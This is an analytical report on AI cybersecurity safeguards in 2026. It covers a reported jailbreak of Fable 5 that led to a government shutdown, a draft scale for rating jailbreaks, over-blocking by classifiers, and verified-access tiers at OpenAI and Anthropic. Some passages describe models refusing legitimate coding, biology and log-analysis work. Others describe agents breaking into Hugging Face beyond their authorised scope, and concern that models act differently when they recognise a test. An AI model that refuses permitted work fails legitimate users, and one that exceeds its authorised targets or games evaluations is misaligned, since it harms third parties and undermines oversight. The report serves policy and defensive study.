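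A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had shown a "lack of seriousness." The source said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the government gave it 90 minutes to do so and no details of the threat. It is unclear how much Anthropic had learned from Amazon by then, so it is hard to say whether its refusal was reckless or reasonable.

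Fortune (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that US officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor's sources were anonymous, and it could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not what the same technique would have produced on difficult software, where Mythos-level models can do things that others cannot. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

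Before bringing Fable 5 back on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in some of the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies to a technique that Anthropic already knew and had trained the classifier to recognise. It does not predict how well the classifier will block the new techniques that attackers look for.

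The model was also offline during the repair. It returned nearly three weeks after its suspension, though negotiations with the government took up some of that time. If a serious jailbreak took that long to fix while the public still had access, attackers would have ample time to use it. Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is creating a team to watch for reports around the clock.

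### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides in June had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that treating any narrow jailbreak as reason enough to withdraw a model could "halt all new model deployments", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. If Anthropic is right, somebody has to decide which failures are tolerable.

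Anthropic has drafted a scale for the purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores for four criteria. The June case shows how they work:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. On Anthropic's evidence this was zero, because weaker public models could do the same.
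- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. Amazon's worked on several, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that it was narrow.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. If Moussouris is right that the researchers asked ordinary questions, it took little skill with AI models. Their one demonstration was still some way from an attack on a real organisation.
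- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. Amazon reported it privately, which lowers the score. But officials heard within days that several other companies had also got past the safeguards, which would raise it if they had used similar methods.

Under the draft rules, a technique that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other three scores. The June technique would therefore be CJS-0, however easy it was to find or use. If an assessor thought it might also work on harder flaws, its capability gain score would be above zero, the other three scores would count, and the level could be much higher. The rating therefore depends mostly on capability gain, and the published evidence on that criterion is incomplete.

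Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is a sensible measure of present harm but a poor measure of a safeguard's reliability, because the same failure can receive a serious score at one time and zero later.

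Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if a narrow technique has produced a new critical flaw in common software or if no quick repair exists, but they may never lower it. This limits a developer's ability to play down a bad result, but it does not help if the developer has set the first score too low.

CNAS proposes four different criteria: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, how dangerous the released content is, how many people could reproduce the technique, and whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. The last criterion is important for cyberattacks, since a full intrusion takes many steps, but Anthropic's draft has no separate score for it. CNAS would also have government agencies reproduce each jailbreak and variations on it, which would fill the gap in the evidence from June.

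Any such scale is useful only if people report the jailbreaks they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* considers Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 much more transparent than usual. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can also tell other affected companies. However, Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes altogether.

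### The price of a wide margin

Anthropic admitted that the classifier it trained after the Amazon report flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it restricted coding tasks and censored basic questions in biology. If the Amazon technique was as harmless as Anthropic maintains, Anthropic inconvenienced these users to block something that was not dangerous.

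Legitimate users lost the most in biology, where Anthropic had blocked almost everything at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that useful and dangerous work often look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A well-funded weapons programme could present its work as research of this kind. Anthropic chose to block too much and release the model for everything else because, it says, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

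In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom with much less risk of interruption. Anthropic also says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier has become more accurate or only more lenient.

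The safeguards matter because Anthropic judges the underlying model to be dangerous. The company rates Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, the level for significant help with known weapons, and places it below CB-2 with some uncertainty. Fable 5.1 is the same model, so only the safeguards keep its public users from getting that help.

Anthropic has loosened the cyber filters as well. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims a 60% reduction in false positives (harmless requests that the filters block). Part of the reduction comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access, though it may not develop exploits for them. Because the model's cyber abilities had grown, Anthropic kept a wide margin around what remained forbidden, and Fable 5.1 still blocks requests more readily than Opus 5. The company says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the new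 model, though less severe ones may exist.

OpenAI reports similar progress, saying that in its tests Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But two days before the launch, the company warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged a downside for organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses.

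Better classifiers can learn to tell a patient's question from a weapon-maker's, because the wording differs, but they cannot tell a virologist from a weapon-maker who asks for the same thing in the same words. In August, Fable 5 still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic intends to serve those researchers by checking who they are.

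## The case for fuller access for verified users

The wording of a dual-use request may not show its purpose, so supporters of verified access want the provider to consider the user as well. The provider would check who is asking and which systems that person is authorized to test, then allow work that it blocks for everyone else. The public would keep the filtered model, while specialists could get help with requests that are otherwise blocked because criminals would make them too.

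OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) illustrates the idea with a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a scanner for affected versions instead. For a verified defender, the same model wrote and tested the exploit. When the user then asked to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more closely vetted customers, built the attack and tried it on a local test server. The request gave a web address but no proof that the user had permission to attack it, so the provider had to rely on what it already knew about the customer.

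Project Glasswing gives some idea of what vetted defenders can achieve. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the figure comes from 33 survey reports by partners who classified their findings differently. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners had repaired or would have found with a public model.

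### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) called that model the company's most capable in cybersecurity so far. Individuals could verify their identity automatically to face fewer blocks, and a few organisations received more permissive models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that individuals sent a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to apply separately.

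In April OpenAI added tiers to its cyber defence programme and offered users in the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could analyse compiled programs without their source code. The company was then expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

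That changed in August, when the programme took its present form with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red is for people who develop exploits or test networks by attacking them, and it came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI trained it both to refuse less and to be better at finding zero-days and chaining exploits. Red members now had a more capable tool than the public for some kinds of attack, which made admitting the wrong person more dangerous.

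In November, GPT-6 Cyber became the first of these specialised models to reach the Critical level. OpenAI gave it to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to the whole tier within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer.

While the Red tier gained stronger models, OpenAI limited what Blue members could do with its newest ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol apply their standard safeguards to Blue members, and only Red members can get fewer refusals.

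Approval alone does not change the safeguards in either tier. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that the controls are off by default and that a workspace owner has to enable them. In Codex, the company's coding tool, the user also turns on a Daybreak switch before making a request. An approved employee can therefore keep the ordinary safeguards for ordinary work.

### Anthropic's three tiers

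Anthropic's first Cyber Verification Program, which began in April, had a single level, which reduced the safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet for vetted professionals. Approval could be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) says Claude blocked his work one morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon.

On 6 October Anthropic merged this programme with Project Glasswing and created three tiers. All of them include Mythos models.

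- Defense Access covers responding to break-ins, analysing malware, and finding and confirming vulnerabilities. Individual researchers can apply, as can operators of critical infrastructure of any size. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the announcement, gives regional hospitals and municipal utilities as examples. The new tier therefore reaches smaller defenders than Glasswing did.
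- Red Team Access adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team is a group that does this for a living. Only organisations can apply.
- Specialized Access is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every new applicant together with the US government. Glasswing members move into this tier and need no new approval for the models they already use.

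Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits.

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules as of late 2026, based on OpenAI's pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An API key is a password that a program uses to access the model. Phishing-resistant login is a login method that a fake login page cannot defeat.

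| | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Anthropic: Defense | Anthropic: Red Team | Anthropic: Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Individuals and organisations, with separate approval | Individuals and organisations, no default limit on users | Organisations, up to 75 users | Organisations, up to 25 users |
| What the company checks | Identity or organisation, planned work, legal declarations | The same, plus a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work | The same, plus evidence of professional testing | The same, plus authority to test critical systems |
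| What stays blocked | Most exploit development | Little, but customers may use it only on systems they have authority to test | Most multistage attacks | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems | Fewest blocks, though bans on extortion and mass destruction of data still apply |
| Login and keys | Hardware key for individuals | Hardware key for individuals, single sign-on for organisations | Multi-factor login and seven-day API keys, stricter from 15 December | Phishing-resistant login, API keys off in Anthropic's console | The same, plus single sign-on |
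| Network | Approved addresses optional | Approved addresses by default for GPT-6 Cyber through the API | No special rule | Controls on outgoing connections | Controls on outgoing connections |
| Data retention | Zero retention only by separate arrangement | Zero retention only by separate arrangement | Required, with exemptions | Required, with exemptions | Required, with exemptions |

Both companies also restrict what customers may do for others. OpenAI does not let members resell their access or use it in products for outside users. Anthropic lets a security firm use the model on a client's behalf if Anthropic has approved the service and the client receives only work that the firm's staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model. Without these rules, an approved firm could pass its access on to people the provider had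 never checked.

### What the tiers change

In OpenAI's test of advanced cybersecurity requests, described earlier, Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's response rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red responded to 95.0% of them. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, responded to 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

The gain under Blue is so small because two separate layers cause refusals. Approval for Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still makes it refuse these requests. OpenAI had to train a different model to avoid those refusals. The same gap between the two tiers appeared again in November, when GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench and GPT-6 Astra under Daybreak Blue refused all of them, ETV Bharat reports.

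One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Cookies keep users logged in to websites, so a thief who steals them may be able to get into the victim's accounts. Of the four versions OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. In May, the company had said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft. A credential thief needs such a program, but a professional tester may need one too, so at this level of access, whether the answer does harm depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI has approved the right person.

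Anthropic keeps the same model and adjusts the classifiers around it. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model attempted each challenge five times with each tier's safeguards.

- Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, they blocked 46 trials at some point, and the other four succeeded.
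- With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 trials succeeded.

With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, nearly the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. The remaining blocks in that tier therefore did not limit these operations. Anthropic intended this, since penetration testers carry out such operations for their clients.

The four successes in 50 trials with Defense Access are harder to judge. Anthropic does not intend that tier for full attacks, and individuals can join it within days. Every trial that the classifier did not block succeeded, so in those cases the classifier was the only obstacle. The success rate was 8%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. It could also lie outside that range, because five attempts at the same challenge are not independent.

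Both companies tested their own products, and both measured what happens after a user is admitted. Their results therefore don't show whether the Red tiers keep criminals out. To judge that, outsiders would need other figures, such as how many false applications the reviewers catch and how many approved accounts they later close for misuse. Anthropic says its results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced abilities with more defenders, but the results support that conclusion only if the verification works, which the benchmark did not measure.

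### Whether the right people get in

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical passport, driving licence or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. These checks make it harder to open many accounts under invented names, and they give the company a real name if it later discovers misuse. They reveal much less about what the applicant wants to do. A criminal could pay somebody with a clean record to pass the check with their own document and face, then hand over the account.

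For organisations, the provider mostly checks the company and leaves it to choose the staff. OpenAI may verify an enterprise customer by reviewing the organisation, without checking each user's identity. Anthropic accepts a penetration testing firm for Red Team Access on one piece of evidence in the firm's own name, which can be a professional accreditation or a single recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Such a credit proves that the firm can find vulnerabilities, but a skilled criminal group could also earn one legitimately.

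A smaller firm without that evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and proof of recent work. These conditions would stop a hastily created front company, though perhaps not one planned well in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and does not promise to approve every applicant who meets the requirements. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

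Anthropic also relies on customers to report their own compliance with some of the security rules. A Red Team applicant declares that it carries out background checks on its staff and that its testers use devices the organisation controls. Anthropic can enforce other rules itself. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its API key settings meet the tier's requirements.

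Permission to attack a particular target is harder to confirm than a user's identity. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI tells members to use the models only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Both providers largely take the customer's word for this. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission.

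Stricter checks also exclude honest people. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation that has done nothing wrong, including the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on the model's capabilities. A competent defender may therefore get no access because of its country or line of business.

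Verification also reduces users' privacy. Under the privacy policy Anthropic introduced in July, an identity check may collect the user's identity document, a photo or video of them, and measurements of their face. Vineet Kumar, founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, told NDTV in *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* that collecting such records concentrates a lot of sensitive information in one place. Anthropic said the policy was unrelated to Fable or Mythos, but its security programme relies on the same kind of check.

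### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who cannot pass verification can steal a verified user's account. Anthropic has already seen misuse through stolen company credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Such misuse is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary. Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves because they have fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave this reason when it told individual members to set up hardware security keys by 1 September, in an email that one member shared on Bubbles.

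A hardware key is a small device that the user must have with them to log in. It works only with the genuine website, so a thief who steals a password through a fake page still cannot log in. Under its rules from May, OpenAI accepted a declaration from organisations that their single sign-on, the shared login their employees use, resists phishing.

API keys need separate protection because programs use them without a person present. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has approved. It rejects requests from any other address, even if they carry a valid key, as OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains. The list of approved addresses does not cover users who sign in through a browser, and it would not stop an intruder already inside the customer's network.

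Anthropic limits how long a stolen key remains useful. Keys under Defense Access expire within seven days, and from 15 December that tier no longer allows keys. Customers are to move to a system that gives their programs temporary credentials. Seven days is still long enough for some attacks. In AISI's December tests, a model with its safeguards off usually took over a simulated research firm in less than two days.

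Neither a hardware key nor an address list stops an employee who logs in normally and misuses the model. The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could do this, and Anthropic lets only members of the team named in the application use the two higher tiers. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it complies.

Defense Access is much looser in this respect. It has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies automatically to everyone in the organisation, including people who do no security work. The reported leak of Mythos Preview in April shows why this matters, because one member of the group involved worked for a contractor. Anthropic requires most Defense Access members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, since an insider's identity doesn't indicate whether they will misuse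 the model.

### Agents that leave the authorised scope

A verified and honest user can still cause an attack if the model goes beyond its instructions. In July, OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves. While pursuing a test task, the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be a target. Verifying users would not have prevented this, because OpenAI itself was running the agents.

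OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised and built a test, ExploitGym Honeypot, to measure whether it does. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the test. The model receives a difficult assignment surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as a violation, even if it would help with the assignment. GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added its normal safety instructions, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

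In 10,000 runs, those rates would mean about 7 violations instead of 551. This is a large improvement on the test, but it may not carry over fully to real work. The test draws on the Hugging Face incident, and so did a simulation used in GPT-6 Cyber's training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The model may have learned to avoid violations in that kind of situation better than in others. OpenAI also still worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

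The outside evidence does more to confirm the problem than to show that the solution works. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had identified 19 cases in which models went beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation that began in late July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another laboratory's models. All 19 occurred inside simulated networks, before GPT-6 Cyber existed.

Customers can limit the damage themselves. OpenAI advises them to run the models in isolated environments, without access to sensitive systems or the open internet, and to specify which actions are authorised. It also strongly encourages them to use a mode of Codex that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. The isolation needs regular testing, because the agents that reached Hugging Face were also running in a test environment.

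### Biology and Google's first release

Approval for cybersecurity work does not give a customer fuller access for biology. Anthropic states that its other safeguards, including those for research biology, still apply in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program. It invites biomedical research organisations to apply separately for Mythos 5.2. But the blocking rates and trials described above all concern cybersecurity, so they provide no evidence about how well verified access would work for biology.

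The argument for verification only partly applies to biology. A virologist's employer and publications can be evidence of a harmless purpose, as a penetration tester's accreditation can. But a tester works on a system whose owner can consent to the attack and switch the system off if something goes wrong. Nobody can consent on behalf of the people a pathogen might infect. Admitting the wrong person could also do more harm, so a biology programme would need stricter checks than Defense Access, which an individual can obtain in two days with an identity document and a description of the work.

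When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it put vetted cybersecurity defenders ahead of other users, as Riley notes, and withheld the model from the public for the time being. That first release was closer to Project Glasswing than to Daybreak, where the public can use the main model and verification determines how much of its ability a user gets.

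## The case that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers

Verified access requires defenders to apply, wait for an answer and stay within the provider's limits. Criminals do not have to do any of this. Some security professionals conclude that restrictions on strong models hurt defence more than attack.

Critics of restrictions argue that attackers have more ways around them than defenders do. A criminal can steal an account, find a jailbreak, or download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing. A company's security team will not steal accounts, and it may lose its own if it tries to get past a filter. When a filter refuses both of them, the criminal tries another method, while the security team contacts customer support. On this view, false refusals and slow approvals hurt defenders almost exclusively.

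In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercial hosted model, but the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face had to use GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to find out what the attackers had done.

Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". He also said defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or ones almost as powerful. That assumption is prudent for planning a defence, but it is not evidence that most attackers have such models.

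*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that access controls fail once the capability spreads, because they then restrict only the people who choose to obey them. Anthropic expected many competitors to catch up within a year, so even a successful restriction might not work for long.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests to build an exploit, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers, and blocks them all. If the attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, the provider has delayed 990 pieces of defensive work while barely hindering the attackers. If they can't, it may have prevented ten attacks, and one attack on a hospital can do more damage than delaying many security tests. The argument therefore depends on how good the attackers' alternatives are.

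But if a good open-weight model is available, defenders can download it too, as Hugging Face did. The imbalance is greatest when attackers get a strong model in ways that honest people will not use, such as theft or jailbreaks. It also exists where defenders lack the hardware to run an open-weight model or have employers who forbid using one.

### The open letter of June 2026

The argument received its most prominent support after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Two days later, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. The signatories ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the export controls on both models and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks in future.

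The letter had just over 40 signatories on the first evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They included Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report on Fable 5; the computer scientist Paul Vixie; and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. The number had reached about 100 when The Next Web published *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, and nearly 150 by 16 June. Several signatories run security businesses, so they have a commercial interest in getting the best models, but they also know what defensive work requires.

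The signatories accept that AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write exploits, and they call Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding flaws. But they object that the weakness Amazon reported exists in other leading models, and that the government has "taken the best models away from defenders".

Moussouris's account of the Amazon research explains the objection to the order. As Willison (2026) relays it, the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix code. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that test the patches. Such a script has to check whether the flaw still works, so it can closely resemble an exploit. A provider that blocks everything resembling an exploit will therefore block some repairs. However, the researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, so their work does not show how much the same method would help an attacker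 find new ones.

*FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, by flyingpenguin, interprets the letter as a claim that the models are nothing special, and accuses many of the people behind it of having argued the opposite nine weeks earlier. That accusation is fair against anyone who argued both positions. But the letter itself is consistent, because a model can be the best available for defence overall even if other models share one particular weakness.

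Not all the signatories opposed regulation. AI Village, a community of AI and security researchers that helped draft the letter, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies, but it wanted a more grounded and transparent process.

The letter appeared too soon to include evidence that the shutdown had harmed defenders. Stamos also told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Later events only partly support his claim, since Anthropic tightened Fable's cyber filters in July but had loosened them by September.

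### Complaints about Daybreak Blue

In November the complaints were about OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes Max Justicz, a co-founder of a robotics start-up who looks for software flaws as a hobby. Justicz had once found a vulnerability in code used by the Ubuntu operating system, and he used GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue, to search the same code for flaws at least as bad. Within two hours the model found one that could let an attacker take control of Ubuntu servers. Justicz reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the code and issued a patch.

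Justicz said OpenAI then appeared to have "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities. He based this on his own experience, not a controlled comparison. But OpenAI did tighten restrictions on Blue members later that month, when it applied the standard safeguards of its GPT-6.2 models to them. This matters because the tier seems most valuable for finding vulnerabilities, as Justicz did.

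His story also supports the case for restriction. He joined the programme by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and a criminal who did the same could have found the flaw in two hours and kept quiet about it. Fernholz reports that limits on Blue may keep dangerous abilities from bad actors, but that professionals feel handicapped while attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

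The Daybreak Blue tier was more useful for some work than it looked in OpenAI's August test of refusals, where its members gained almost nothing. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue outperformed the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting, according to The Next Web. The specialised model was also worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports. These are OpenAI's own results and predate the changes Justicz complained about, but they show that a member without the most permissive model could still do a lot of useful defensive work.

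A second dispute concerned members' data. In late October OpenAI began telling members that it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse". *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this applied even to users who had set their accounts not to share data. Members feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with their businesses. A researcher's sessions may also describe unpatched flaws.

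Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that members could still refuse to let the company train models on their Daybreak use. He told Johnson that OpenAI would use the data only for safety, to prevent abuse of its models, and that the message was meant to make this clear. The use he described is narrower than the one given in the message, which was to improve models in general.

If OpenAI keeps to Matin's version, members need not fear competition, though they have no obvious way to check whether it does. He did not say that they could also refuse the safety use. The two uses may also be hard to separate, because safeguards such as classifiers are themselves trained models. Independent researchers therefore had to give up some control over their own work to get access, and OpenAI could change those terms after they had joined.

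### A private company decides who is a defender

OpenAI and Anthropic write the admission rules, judge the applications and sell the product. They can change what a tier allows after members have built their work around it. A security firm may therefore depend on a company that could become its competitor, and a rejected applicant can do little except apply again.

The companies can reply that both their programmes are open to individuals. Justicz, a robotics executive who does this work as a hobby, was admitted. However, admission is easiest where access is most limited. Anthropic's Red Team tier, for instance, takes only organisations.

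People without the usual credentials can sometimes earn fuller access by proving their skill. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes three researchers in India, at a small company called Hacktron, who took part in OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They hoped to help OpenAI and then get one of its less restricted cyber models. Using Claude Opus 4.8, they found a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's user forum but could not exploit it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the team could enter the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users. The work took under three days, and one of the three, Mohan Pedhapati, estimated that it would have taken him two to three months alone.

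According to Zhang's *Partnering with OpenAI*, OpenAI later made Hacktron a partner and gave it broader access through Daybreak Red. So a small foreign team can reach the top tier, but few researchers could qualify by breaking into the accounts of OpenAI users. The case also weakens the claim that attackers don't need the newest models. A skilled team failed with one model version and succeeded with the next, so a few months' delay in access could matter to an attacker too.

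A government could decide which defenders get access instead of the companies, but the June order was worse for foreign defenders than the companies' own selection, which admits some defenders abroad. AI Village notes that the order required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and that Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone.

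The letter's demand for transparency could also apply to the companies. OpenAI says "thousands" of professionals take part in Daybreak, but outsiders cannot tell from that number how many applicants it refused, why, or from which countries. They would need this information to judge whether the selection is fair.

### Small firms and defenders abroad

Large organisations have usually received access first. Project Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers before the rest of the tier. Cost can also exclude people. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits, which is a lot for a small charity or an unpaid programmer.

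OpenAI has responded partly by reaching small organisations through their suppliers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that began in June and lets security vendors use GPT-5.5 with verified access in the products and services they sell. By August, companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike could build the models into their products, Axios reports. A dentist's office can benefit from this without any security expertise. A small security firm gains less, because it may have to buy from larger competitors work it would rather do itself.

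OpenAI also subsidises direct access. Its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, which Fernholz describes as support for people in the programme who protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Credits make the models affordable, but they don't help anyone OpenAI has refused to admit. They also cost OpenAI less than their face value if its prices exceed its costs.

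Abroad, OpenAI has mostly given access to public institutions in allied countries. It lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is using Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes.

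ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for the EU's institutions, also reviewed 27 software projects with models from OpenAI and others. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws the review found and confirmed 95% as genuine. This is good evidence that defenders outside the United States can use the models well. But a government's NATO membership does not help a private researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo, who must still apply alone.

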